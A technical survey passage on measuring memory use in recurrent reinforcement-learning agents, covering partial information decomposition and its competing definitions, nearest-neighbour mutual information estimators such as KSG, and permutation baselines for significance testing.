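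Measuring memory from the hidden state also requires the researcher to capture all of the memory. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* tests a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, on a task that requires two bits of memory. A simplified, discrete readout of the network's state measured only 1.06 bits because it missed information carried by the rest of the state. Measuring memory from recorded behaviour avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where in the network the agent stores information.

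The hidden state can reveal memory that the history misses if the agent's memory contains private randomness. For example, an agent might secretly flip a coin at the start, wait, and later turn left or right according to the result. Its history contains no trace of the coin before the turn, so the memory terms computed from the history are zero, while using the hidden state gives one bit.

Neither approach detects a cue that the agent stores in its own position, as Déletang and colleagues' memoryless agent did, because both measures condition on the current observation, which removes the cue.

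### Extending the idea to continuous data

Dann and colleagues named continuous observations as the main open problem and suggested variational methods, which replace an unknown probability distribution with a trained model. *Divide-and-Remember* takes this route. With m for the memory and π for the trained policy, it uses the bound

I(aₜ; m | oₜ) ≥ ℍ(aₜ | oₜ) + average of log π(aₜ | oₜ, m)

The better the policy predicts the expert's actions, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. The entropy term does not depend on the policy or the memory, so training only has to improve the predictions. On 16 simulated tasks, robots trained on this principle succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a policy without memory.

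This makes the bound useful for training, but measuring memory use in bits also requires ℍ(aₜ|oₜ). Estimating this entropy with a memoryless model tends to make the memory score too high, so the result would no longer be a lower bound.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, used a simpler measure that also needs only behaviour. They trained a small network to predict a robot's current action from its previous one, and compared the prediction error for the policy with the error for the human demonstrations it had learned from. In three simulated tasks, policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the demonstrations. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, were much less predictable, although they received long observation histories. Predictability alone is not evidence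 of memory, because the measure does not condition on the current observation and a reactive robot that moves smoothly also has predictable actions.

Tessera and colleagues come closest to a continuous version of Memory Lens because they estimate history-action relevance with nearest-neighbour estimators instead of counts. They acknowledge that these estimators are also biased in finite samples, especially when histories are long or there are many possible actions.

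## Information that observation and memory share or give only together

An agent with a high history-action relevance may act on its memory alone or, like the XOR agent, on memory and observation combined. Partial information decomposition can separate these cases. Williams and Beer introduced it in 2010 to divide up the information that several sources give about a target. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two letters. If both contain the same message, the reader needs only one, and the information is shared. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful alone, and the information is synergistic.

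### Three equations for four quantities

With the observation O and the hidden state H as sources and the action A as the target, there are four quantities: the information unique to the observation, the information unique to memory, the shared information and the synergistic information. Three equations connect them to ordinary mutual information:

I(O;A) = shared + unique(O)

I(H;A) = shared + unique(H)

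I(O,H;A) = shared + unique(O) + unique(H) + synergy

Subtracting the first equation from the third shows what history-action relevance consists of:

I(H;A|O) = unique(H) + synergy

H has to be the hidden state before the update. If H were the updated state, I(O;A|H) would always be zero. Unique(O) and synergy would then also be zero, provided none of the four quantities can be negative, and all the observation's information about the action would count as shared.

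Three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns. For example, all three still hold if we add 0.1 bits to both the shared information and the synergy and subtract 0.1 bits from each unique term. Ordinary information theory has no fourth equation, so one of the four quantities must be defined separately.

For the simplest one-bit agents, the decomposition can be calculated without choosing a measure of shared information, as long as no quantity can be negative. For the XOR agent, neither source gives any information alone, so the shared and unique terms are zero and the whole bit is synergistic. For the agent whose memory copies its observation, each source gives the full bit and the two together give no more, so the whole bit is shared. The decomposition therefore distinguishes both agents from one that uses only its memory, whose whole bit is unique to memory.

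For an agent that acts only when O and M are both 1, each source alone gives 0.31 bits about the action, and the two together give 0.81. The equations do not determine the shared information or the synergy in this case. The shared information can be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, and the synergy is always 0.19 bits larger.

### Rival definitions

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to filling this gap and find no consensus on the best one. Researchers have proposed many properties that a good definition should have, but some of these contradict each other, so no definition can have them all. Four of the definitions show how far apart the answers can be:

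- **Minimum mutual information** sets the shared information equal to the smaller of I(O;A) and I(H;A). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes it as a common choice.
- **The decision-based definition**, by Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), gives memory unique information only if there is some decision in which a person who sees the memory could do better than one who sees the observation. In mathematical terms, unique(H) is the smallest I(H;A|O) possible without changing how O relates to A or how H relates to A. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses it for language models.
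- **Hi-Fi**, which *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) analyses, sets unique(H) to the smaller of I(H;A) and I(H;A|O). Shared and synergistic information are then never both above zero.
- **Shared exclusions** measures how much more likely the action becomes once we learn that at least one source has its current value, without learning which. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, explain that this definition allows negative values, which they interpret as misleading information.

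Applied to the T-maze with one corridor cell, where the agent follows its stored cue nine times out of ten, they give these values in bits:

| Definition | Shared | Unique to observation | Unique to memory | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 0.265 | 0.735 | 0 | 0.265 |
| Decision-based | 0 | 1 | 0.265 | 0 |
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 1 | 0.265 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | −0.150 | 0.415 |

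Every row satisfies the three equations, and its last two columns add up to the same history-action relevance, 0.265 bits. But the information unique to memory is 0.265 bits under two definitions, zero under another and negative under the last. The decision-based definition and Hi-Fi can also disagree. For the agent that acts only when both bits are 1, the decision-based definition gives 0.31 bits of shared information, the same as minimum mutual information, while Hi-Fi gives none.

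The disagreement in the T-maze resembles a much older dispute, which can be illustrated by an agent with four actions, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent always picks the action that spells out its observed bit and its stored bit. Williams and Beer's original definition gives one shared bit and one synergistic bit. Critics considered this absurd, because the two bits are independent and each source would be expected to give one unique bit. Liardi and colleagues point out, however, that the names of the actions are arbitrary. If the actions are called A, B, C and D, it is no longer obvious that each source determines a separate part of the action. Similarly, in the T-maze, the observation determines whether the agent turns and the cue determines the direction.

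Allowing negative values also changes the results for the simplest agents. Ehrlich and colleagues calculate that shared exclusions gives 0.415 bits of shared information when the target copies one random bit and ignores another. Observation and memory would therefore appear to share information in a purely reactive agent with a random, unused bit in memory, and the information unique to its memory would be −0.415 bits.

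### Ingel and colleagues' experiment

In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) used the decomposition to follow a recurrent agent through training. The target is the agent's next hidden state, H′, rather than its action. The sources are the agent's current hidden state, H, and the true state of the environment, E, which can include things the agent does not observe.

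They started from three measures that Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed in 2008, two for an agent's autonomy and one for how well it models its environment:

A₀ = I(H′;H|E) = unique(H) + synergy

A* = I(H′;H) = shared + unique(H)

NTIC = I(H′;E) − I(H′;E|H) = shared − synergy

A₀ is meant for situations where the environment affects the agent but not the other way round, and A* for those where the agent drives the environment. Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC), when positive, measures how far the agent's internal state models regularities in the environment. None of these three measures depends on how shared information is defined. Ingel and colleagues used the decision-based definition to divide them further, and found qualitatively similar results with the shared-exclusions definition.

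In the main experiment, the agent had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. It earned 1 for each correct symbol and lost 0.9 for each wrong one. Before each pass through the pattern, the environment randomly either showed the agent the symbols or replaced them with zeros. The researchers tested 11 hiding probabilities from 0 to 1 and, for each probability, trained 30 agents with different random starting weights. The agents were deep Q-networks with an LSTM of 32 units as memory. Every 100 training steps, the researchers paused training and recorded 600 time steps (20 episodes of 30). They sorted the memory values into 15 bins of equal width and estimated all probabilities by counting.

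The paper does not explain how 32 units became one binned value. A variable with 15 possible values has at most log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits of entropy, but in some plots the axes for total information and information unique to memory extend to 6 bits, so the state may have combined the bins of several units. Even a single 15-valued state would have 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 possible combinations of next memory, current memory and environment state, more than twice the 600 recorded steps. When a reviewer warned about problems with histogram estimates, Ingel and colleagues replied that convergence is guaranteed for a fixed number of bins. That is true as the number of steps grows without limit, but it doesn't limit the error after 600 steps.

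### What the researchers found

At the end of training, A₀'s share of the total information I(H′;H,E) rose almost monotonically with the hiding probability. The share was small up to a hiding probability of 0.5 and dominant above that. Measured in bits, A₀ fell as the hiding probability rose, but the total fell faster. Synergy was close to zero, so almost all of A₀ was information unique to memory.

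The researchers also compared the measures with the agents' success, the fraction of correct symbols. In one test they replaced each visible symbol with a false one 20% of the time, expecting agents that relied on memory to be less affected. The correlations below include measurements from the whole of training and all 30 agents:

| Hiding probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
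| Shared information and normal success | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Information unique to memory and success with false symbols | −0.13 | −0.29 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Unique information correlates more strongly with success under noise when the pattern is usually hidden, but the highest correlation is still modest. The correlation is also weak evidence that memory protects against noise. At a hiding probability of 0.9, only a tenth of the symbols are visible, so the test's false symbols change about 2% of what the agent observes, and success under noise must be close to normal success. The two measures could also be correlated only because both change as training progresses.

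In another test, the researchers changed the pattern to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they could not. The information measures had no useful relation to success here, as expected if nearly all agents behaved alike. The behaviour does show that most agents followed their observations when they had them and otherwise relied on memory. Such an agent would also copy false symbols in the noise test, however well it remembered the pattern.

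The choice of target and sources limits what we can infer about the agent's actions. Suppose an agent acts only on its observation but also keeps a random bit in memory, unchanged from step to step. The old bit predicts the new one perfectly, so one bit of information is unique to memory, although the agent never uses it to act.

The opposite error is also possible. If the pattern is always hidden and the agent keeps perfect track of its position in the pattern, its actions come entirely from memory. But E also contains the position, so with three memory states all log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits are shared and A₀ is zero. Using the observation, which is always 0, as the source instead of E would make all 1.58 bits unique to memory. The high measured share of A₀ must reflect either something in memory beyond the true position, such as how long ago the pattern was visible, or estimation error. Shared information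 increases as the agent learns to follow the hidden pattern, which would explain why it tracked success so closely at high hiding probabilities.

Ingel and colleagues also studied an agent that collects food in a 5 × 5 grid, where they could calculate all probabilities exactly. This agent had no memory, so they defined its internal state as the set of corners it was heading for. As the agent learned to go to the food, shared information increased and A* decreased. When food rarely disappeared, the best policy was to always follow the food, and the information unique to the agent's state fell to zero.

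### Continuous observations and hidden states

Ingel and colleagues used binning as a workaround because the only estimator they knew of for continuous variables was limited to one-dimensional ones. *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021) had extended shared exclusions to any mixture of discrete and continuous variables in theory, but gave no practical way to estimate it from data.

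Nearest-neighbour methods have since filled part of this gap. Barà, Antonacci and colleagues (2024), in *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables*, cover a discrete target with continuous sources, which is the usual situation for a recurrent agent with a fixed set of actions. They use Williams and Beer's definition:

shared = Σ p(a) · min[ i(a;O), i(a;H) ]

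Here i(a;O) is the information that the observation gives about a particular action a, and i(a;H) is the same for the hidden state. The method adapts the KSG estimator, a nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information. For each recorded step, it finds the distance to the k-th closest step with the same action, using the observation and hidden state together. It then counts how many steps lie within that distance in the observation alone and in the hidden state alone. The observation or hidden state is informative about the action if steps with that action are more common within its neighbourhood than in the whole recording.

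Barà and colleagues tested the method on a continuous version of XOR, in which the target depends on whether two random numbers have the same sign. The information is purely synergistic when both signs are equally likely. With 300 samples, the estimates followed the true values. The error was largest for the total information and the synergy, which require a search in both sources at once, and it grew with more dimensions, fewer samples and larger k. Each source in these tests was a single number, far simpler than a hidden state with dozens of units. The results also depend on the chosen definition. In the T-maze, Williams and Beer's definition gives the same values as minimum mutual information, so even a perfect estimate would show no information unique to memory.

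For continuous actions, such as a robot's torques, Ehrlich and colleagues provide an estimator based on shared exclusions. It estimates the shared information from steps where the action and at least one of the sources are similar, so the result depends on the relative scale of the sources. Multiplying every hidden unit by ten would change the shared information, even with unlimited data, but not the true mutual information. Ehrlich and colleagues regard the choice of scale as unavoidable and recommend basing it on what the variables mean, which is difficult for hidden units. They left an estimator for mixed discrete and continuous variables to future work.

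Their continuous examples also include extreme values. When the target was a slightly noisy copy of one source and unrelated to the other, the total information was 6.64 bits. The method assigned 5.53 bits to shared information and −5.53 bits to the irrelevant source. These values follow from the definition, so more data would not correct them.

Other approaches avoid neighbour searches. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) derives formulas that need only the covariances between the variables. These formulas assume that the sources and target are jointly Gaussian, which discrete actions are not. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) uses trained reversible networks to work with Gaussian variables, because several earlier methods do not scale to continuous, high-dimensional data.

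Recent work on recurrent networks and agents has used the decomposition, or a related measure, for other purposes. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) applies the decomposition to single neurons in a recurrent network that stores patterns. It trains each neuron to maximise the information that two sources, the input from the other neurons and the correct output, share about the neuron's output. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) measures causal emergence, a related quantity, in the internal representations of reinforcement learning agents and finds that it predicts their final reward. Neither paper divides the information about an agent's action between its current observation and its memory.

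## How nearest-neighbour estimators work

The simplest way to make continuous hidden states and observations countable is binning, which Ingel and colleagues used. Binning divides each variable's range into intervals and treats all values in an interval as the same.

A binned estimate of mutual information depends on the size of the bins. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested binning on simulated data with a known mutual information between a three-valued variable and a continuous one, using bins that each held the same number of points. Whatever the true value, the estimate is the entropy of the discrete variable with one point per bin, and zero with all points in one bin. Some size in between gives the right answer, but Ross found no simple way to calculate it from the data. Two simulations with 10,000 points each, which differed only in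 the shape of their distributions, needed about 100 and about 600 points per bin for an accurate estimate.

Extra dimensions make binning worse because the numbers of bins multiply. Even with two bins per unit, a hidden state of 32 units has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, bins. Nearest-neighbour estimators use a small region around each recorded point instead of a fixed grid, and the region is narrower where the data are dense.

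### From distance to density

Nearest-neighbour estimators build on an entropy estimator that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987. It uses the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. If that neighbour is close, the point lies in a dense region.

To turn the distance into a density, draw a region around the point that just reaches the k-th neighbour, and let p be the probability that a new point falls inside it. We don't know p, but for independent samples from any continuous distribution we know the average of its logarithm:

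average of ln p = ψ(k) − ψ(N)

Here ψ is the digamma function, with ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(n+1) = ψ(n) + 1/n. It is close to ln n when n is large. The formula uses ψ instead of ln(k/N) because, although p is k/N on average, the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. The difference matters when there are few neighbours. For example, ψ(3) is 0.92, while ln 3 is 1.10.

The next step is to assume that the density is constant within the region. If the region is a cube with sides of length ε in d dimensions, p is then the density times ε^d. Entropy is minus the average log density, so

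ℍ(X) ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + (d/N) Σ ln ε(i)

where ε(i) is twice the distance from point i to its k-th neighbour. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, point out that constant density is the only approximation in this derivation. It is a good one when the regions are small and a poor one when the nearest neighbours are far away.

### The KSG estimator

Mutual information is a combination of three entropies, I(X;Y) = ℍ(X) + ℍ(Y) − ℍ(X,Y), so one could estimate each separately and combine them. Kraskov and colleagues found a better way, now called the KSG estimator after their initials. Suppose X is a robot's observation and Y a continuous action, such as a torque. For each recorded step i, the method has three parts:

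1. Compare step i with every other step. The distance between two steps is either the distance between their observations or the distance between their actions, whichever is larger. This is the maximum norm. Let r be the distance to the k-th nearest step.
2. Count the steps whose observation is less than r away, whatever their action. This is n_x.
3. Count the steps whose action is less than r away, whatever their observation. This is n_y.

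The estimate, in nats, is the average over all steps:

I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) ]

Take one step from a recording with N = 1000 and k = 3, and suppose n_x = 40 and n_y = 25. Its contribution is

ψ(3) + ψ(1000) − ψ(41) − ψ(26) = 0.923 + 6.907 − 3.701 − 3.239 = 0.89 nats

or 1.28 bits. To see why it is positive, suppose that observation and action were independent. About 40 × 25 / 1000 = 1 step would then be close in both, but there are three. The plain logarithm of this ratio is ln 3 = 1.10, and the digamma function corrects it to 0.89.

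Other steps can contribute negative amounts. With n_x = 100 and n_y = 80, about eight steps would be close in both variables if the variables were independent. Again only three are, so the contribution is −1.17 nats. The mutual information estimate is the average of the contributions from all steps.

### Why one radius reduces the error

If we estimated the three entropies separately, each with k = 3, we would use regions of very different sizes, because the third-nearest step in observation and action together is further away than the third-nearest in observation alone. The error from assuming constant density depends on the size of the region, so the three errors would not cancel.

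Kraskov and colleagues noticed that the entropy formula holds for any k, even if k differs between points. They therefore fix a radius ε in the joint space and count the neighbours within that radius in X and Y separately. All three entropies then use the same ε. The entropies of X and Y together contribute (d_x + d_y) log ε, where d_x and d_y are the dimensions of X and Y. Subtracting the joint entropy removes the same amount, so the final formula contains counts but no distances.

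In *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) measured the correlation between the error in the joint entropy and the error in ℍ(X). For 1,024 points spread evenly over a square, the correlation was 0.13 with separate estimates and 0.93 with a shared radius. For independent Gaussian variables, it rose from 0.46 to 0.68. Because the formula subtracts the joint entropy from the sum of the others, errors in the same direction partly cancel. Gao and colleagues suggest this cancellation is the main reason the KSG estimator is more accurate.

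The cancellation is incomplete even when the density is constant. The k-th neighbour lies exactly r away in either observation or action, but almost never in both. The count is therefore exactly right for one variable and slightly off for the other. Kraskov and colleagues' second formula addresses this by using a rectangle with a separate width for each variable:

I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) − 1/k + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_x) + ψ(n_y) ]

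The counts now include steps on the rectangle's edge. The two formulas usually give very similar results. The first has slightly less random error but more systematic error, which becomes severe only in very high dimensions.

For independent variables, the systematic error seems to disappear. Kraskov and colleagues found an average estimate of zero, within statistical error, for every independent pair of distributions they tried, though they could not prove that this always holds. Individual estimates still scatter around zero and can be negative. For correlated Gaussians, the most precise earlier method, which adapts its bins to the data, had systematic errors about ten times larger than those of Kraskov's method, except with very many points.

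The estimator can underestimate very strong dependence, because no step can contribute more than ψ(N) − ψ(k), or 8.6 bits for N = 1000 and k = 3. If a deterministic policy turns continuous observations into continuously varying torques, the true mutual information is infinite, so the estimate depends mainly on how many steps the researcher recorded.

Strong but finite dependence also violates the assumption of constant density, because the points lie in a narrow band across the square instead of filling it. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which uses mutual information to select test questions for language models, corrects for this. It fits a smaller, rotated rectangle around the k neighbours and raises the estimate according to how much smaller the rectangle is than the square. The corrected estimator led to better selections than the standard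 one.

### Discrete actions

Many agents choose from a short list of actions, such as forward, left and right. The KSG estimator isn't designed for this, because there is no natural distance between "left" and "forward". Ross's version searches for neighbours only among steps with the same action:

1. For step i, find the k-th nearest observation among the other steps with the same action. Let r be its distance.
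2. Count all other steps, with any action, whose observation is at most r away. This is m.
3. Let N_a be the number of steps with that action, including step i.

The estimate is

I(O;A) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ ψ(N_a) + ψ(m) ]

Suppose an agent turns left in 250 of 1,000 steps, and for one of those steps, the third-nearest left turn is the sixth-nearest step overall. Left turns are a quarter of all steps but half of those nearby. This step contributes ψ(1000) + ψ(3) − ψ(250) − ψ(6) = 0.60 nats, or 0.87 bits, to the mutual information estimate. Taking the plain logarithm of the ratio of a half to a quarter would give exactly 1 bit.

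If the three nearest steps were all left turns, m would be 3 and the contribution would be 2 bits, the most that a step with this action can add. Averaged over all actions, this maximum almost equals the entropy of the action, so the estimate has roughly the same upper limit as the true mutual information.

The method works for vectors, so replacing the observation with the hidden state gives I(H;A), and joining the observation and hidden state into one vector gives I(O,H;A). But it needs more than k examples of every action. The implementation in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* returns zero if any value has too few examples. This matters for trained agents because they often use some actions very rarely.

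### Conditioning on the observation

History-action relevance, I(H;A|O), equals I(O,H;A) minus I(O;A). Estimating each term separately with Ross's method would leave errors that don't cancel in the subtraction, because the estimate of I(O,H;A) would use wider regions than the estimate of I(O;A). Estimating entropies separately has the same problem.

The conditional version of the KSG estimator avoids this by using one radius again. It starts from four entropies:

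I(H;A|O) = ℍ(H,O) + ℍ(A,O) − ℍ(H,A,O) − ℍ(O)

For each step, r is now the distance to the k-th nearest step in hidden state, action and observation together, again using the largest of the separate distances. There are three counts of steps less than r away:

- n_HO: steps with a similar hidden state and observation
- n_AO: steps with a similar action and observation
- n_O: steps with a similar observation

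Witter and Houghton (2024), in *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information*, give the resulting formula:

I(H;A|O) ≈ ψ(k) + average of [ ψ(n_O + 1) − ψ(n_HO + 1) − ψ(n_AO + 1) ]

Suppose that 120 steps have an observation similar to that of step i. Of these, 12 have a similar hidden state and 10 have a similar action. If the hidden state gave no further information about the action, we would expect 12 × 10 / 120 = 1 step to be similar in all three. With k = 3, there are three such steps, so step i contributes 0.84 nats, or 1.21 bits. This is the same comparison as before, but only among steps with similar observations.

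If the radius is wide, however, the 120 observations may differ enough to affect what the agent does. The hidden state can then help to predict the action because it contains a more exact record of the current observation. A purely reactive agent could therefore get a positive score. Unlimited computing time to find the neighbours would not prevent this, but more data helps because it makes the radius smaller.

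### Mixed data and repeated values

The conditional formula assumes continuous variables, but a typical agent has a continuous hidden state, a discrete action and observations that may mix discrete and continuous values. The distance between two values can then often be exactly zero. For example, every corridor observation in the T-maze is 101. Many steps can also tie for k-th nearest, which makes the choice of the k-th neighbour arbitrary.

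When continuous data contain ties only because of rounding, Kraskov and colleagues add random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to separate the tied values without noticeably changing anything else. They found that this worked in all their cases.

Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables with Nearest Neighbors*, count the ties instead. Their method treats two categorical values as 0 apart if they are the same and 1 apart if they differ. After finding r, it counts all steps at a distance of r or less in hidden state, action and observation together. Call this number k̃. The other three counts also include steps at exactly r. The contribution of the step is then

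ψ(k) − ψ(n_HO) − ψ(n_AO) + ψ(n_O), if k̃ = k

ln k̃ − ln n_HO − ln n_AO + ln n_O, if k̃ > k

The first line applies when there are no ties at the edge, as with continuous data. The second line applies to repeated values and uses ordinary logarithms because the digamma correction was derived for data without ties.

The one-cell T-maze from the worked example shows how the second line works. In 1,000 steps, about 225 are left turns at the junction with a stored "left" cue. For each of these, r is zero, k̃ is about 225, n_HO and n_AO are about 250, and n_O is about 500, so each contributes ln(225 × 500 / 250²) = 0.59 nats, or 0.85 bits. Wrong turns contribute about −2.3 bits each, and corridor steps contribute nothing. The average over all steps is 0.265 bits, which matches the exact calculation. For fully discrete data with enough repeats, the method amounts to ordinary counting and has the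 same biases.

Earlier estimators for mixed data used k̃ = k whenever r was above zero, even if more steps were tied at that distance. This undercounted the joint neighbours and made the estimate too low. Mesner and Shalizi compared the methods on four kinds of simulated data with 100 to 1,000 observations, and theirs was more accurate at every sample size.

Their final step replaces a negative average with zero, because true conditional mutual information cannot be negative. This is reasonable for a single result but makes the average of many results too high when the true value is zero. Keeping the negative values, which the software allows, avoids this problem when a researcher compares estimates from several training runs.

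### Choosing k

A larger k reduces random variation, because each contribution depends on more points, but it increases systematic error, because the density is less constant across the larger regions. In Kraskov and colleagues' tests, the systematic error of the first formula depended almost entirely on k/N, so doubling both k and N left it nearly unchanged.

"Estimating Mutual Information" recommends setting k, the number of neighbours, between 2 and 4 when measuring mutual information. To test only whether two variables are independent, it suggests a much larger k, up to about half the number of points, because the systematic error appears to vanish under independence. Such a large k is unsuitable for I(H;A|O) because the radius becomes so wide that nearly all observations count as similar, and the estimate no longer conditions on the observation.

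Gao and colleagues describe k values of 4 to 8 as typical, and Mesner and Shalizi used 7 in all their simulations. No single value is right for every data set, so it makes sense to report results for several. If a memory score changes greatly between k = 3 and k = 7, the regions are probably too large or there is too little data.

### Scaling the variables

A nearest-neighbour estimate depends on the units of measurement, although true mutual information does not. Suppose a robot's position ranges from 0 to 100 metres and its hidden units range from −1 to 1. Position then determines almost every nearest neighbour. At steps where r is above 2, all hidden states are within r of each other, so n_HO equals n_O and the estimate of I(H;A|O) is close to zero even if the robot relies heavily on its memory. Measuring position in kilometres would change the estimate.

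Kraskov and colleagues recommend rescaling each variable to unit variance and transforming very uneven distributions to make them more regular. In one of their tests, the estimator failed on the original data and gave excellent results after they took logarithms. But if every unit of a hidden state is rescaled separately, a unit that barely changes gets as much weight as one that stores the road sign, and its small fluctuations can increase the distance between otherwise similar steps.

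The distance between discrete actions also affects the estimate. If two different actions are 1 apart and r is 1 or more, every action counts as similar to every other. Then n_AO equals n_O and k̃ equals n_HO, so the step contributes zero. With standardised hidden states of many units, r can easily exceed 1, and the estimate will be zero whatever the agent does. A simple solution is to make the distance between different actions larger than any other distance in the data. The search then finds only steps with the same action, as in Ross's method.

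Witter and Houghton propose an estimator that finds the h nearest steps separately in X, Y and Z and counts how many appear in more than one of these groups, so it does not compare distances across variables. They can also calculate the bias it would have if X and Y were independent given Z, and subtract that from the estimate. They choose the h that gives the highest corrected estimate. This works well when the dependence is clear but, as they note, makes the result too high when there is little or none, which is a serious drawback for testing whether an agent uses its memory at all.

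### Consistency and convergence

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. Kraskov and colleagues supported their estimator with simulations and an informal derivation. Gao and colleagues later proved that the first KSG formula is consistent if the joint density is smooth, the conditional densities are bounded, and k is larger than both d_x/d_y and d_y/d_x.

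Most of the recurrent policies that Tessera and colleagues trained have a hidden state of 128 units. The proof applies to the mutual information between such a state and a single torque only if k is above 128. It therefore doesn't cover k = 3, although the estimator may still work with that value.

Gao and colleagues also derived limits on the error, for a version of the estimator that ignores points whose neighbours are too far away. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, and the bias at least as fast as

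N^(−1/(d_x + d_y))

For two one-dimensional variables, the typical error therefore shrinks like 1/√N, which is the best possible rate. In higher dimensions, the guaranteed limit on the bias shrinks much more slowly. Halving it takes four times as much data with two dimensions in total, and 2,048 times as much with a ten-dimensional observation and a single torque. The actual bias may shrink faster than the limit, but the slow rate is an early sign that these estimators can do badly with large hidden states.

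Mesner and Shalizi proved consistency for their conditional estimator, which covers mixed data. Their proof requires the number of neighbours, k, to grow with the number of samples, but more slowly, so it does not apply to a fixed k. The proof also requires a limit on how strongly the variables can depend on each other. This rules out a continuous action that is an exact function of the hidden state, unless the observation alone determines the action.

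All these results assume independent samples. Consecutive steps of a rollout are not independent, so 10,000 recorded steps may be worth far fewer.

### From a trained policy to a number in bits

For an agent with discrete actions, the whole measurement goes as follows:

1. Freeze the policy, so that it no longer learns, and run it in its environment with the same action sampling that the results are meant to describe.
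2. At each step, record the observation (with the previous action, if the network receives it), the hidden state and the action.
3. Pool steps from many separate rollouts. If memory matters only in certain situations, such as at a junction, analyse those steps separately as well.
4. Remove variables that never change, rescale the others, and set the distance between different actions.
5. Estimate I(O;A) with Ross's method, or with Mesner and Shalizi's if observations repeat.
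6. For I(H;A|O), find each step's k-th nearest neighbour in hidden state, action and observation together. Count the neighbours within that distance in (H,O), (A,O) and O, and calculate the step's contribution.
7. Average the contributions and divide by ln 2 = 0.693 to convert nats to bits.
8. Repeat the calculation with other values of k, with fewer rollouts and with shuffled actions, to see how much of the number could be estimation error.
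9. Divide by ℍ(A) or ℍ(A|O) if a normalised score is needed.

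## Telling real dependence from estimation error

An estimate of mutual information from a finite recording is rarely exactly zero, even when the true value is. Estimates vary from recording to recording, and some estimators are also too high on average. Suppose an agent picks one of 4 actions at random, whatever it observes, and a researcher estimates I(O;A) by counting over 1,000 steps with 100 possible observations. Each observation occurs about ten times. The mix of actions in those ten steps varies by chance, so the agent appears to prefer different actions after different observations. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment for the bias of entropies estimated by counting, implies an average estimate of about (99 × 3)/(2 × 1,000) = 0.15 nats, or 0.21 bits.

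A researcher can measure this error with a permutation baseline, by shuffling the actions among the recorded steps and repeating the estimate. Shuffling breaks the link between observations and actions but keeps the frequency of each, so the shuffled data in this example also give about 0.21 bits. An estimate of 0.21 bits from the original data is therefore no evidence of dependence, while 0.5 bits would be. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much the estimate varies by chance.

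### Two thresholds

Memory Lens and the diagnostics for cooperative agents both use shuffled actions, but their thresholds differ greatly. Dann and colleagues replaced every current action with a random draw from the overall action frequencies, left the histories unchanged, and recalculated the memory term. They did this 100 times and called a term significant if it was at least as large as the 95th-lowest of the 100 values.

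If the true value is zero and the redrawn data are a fair comparison, the real estimate is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks. It passes if it ranks in the top six, so the false-positive rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. This is reasonable for a single test, but the paper covers three memory terms in each of 49 games, and about nine of these 147 terms would pass even if no policy used its earlier frames. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.03%. With 100 redraws, no term can meet that threshold, because even an estimate that ranks first has a p-value of about 1%. Meeting it would take about 3,000 redraws.

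Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions within each episode and treat a score as meaningful if it exceeds the mean of the shuffled scores. This threshold is very low, because even with a fair baseline, about half of all estimates would pass when the true value is zero.

They then take the highest score among the agents in each run and count a property as present if any training configuration shows it. They call this conservative because they report a property as absent only if no agent has it, but the rule also makes false claims of presence more likely. For memory, they consider only recurrent policies, which they usually trained with two algorithms. If each algorithm's agent had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one would pass 75% of the time.

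Chance alone can't explain why history-action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 tasks. Even if each task independently had a 75% chance of exceeding the baseline, the probability that all 37 would is less than 1 in 40,000. Either the policies' actions really do depend on history in every task, or the baseline is systematically too low.

### What shuffled actions leave out

The baseline is suspect because shuffling the actions removes their dependence on the observation as well as on memory. The hypothesis to test is I(H;A|O) = 0, meaning that memory gives no further information about the action once the observation is known. A purely reactive agent satisfies this hypothesis even if its actions depend strongly on what it observes, but the baseline describes an agent that ignores both its memory and its observation.

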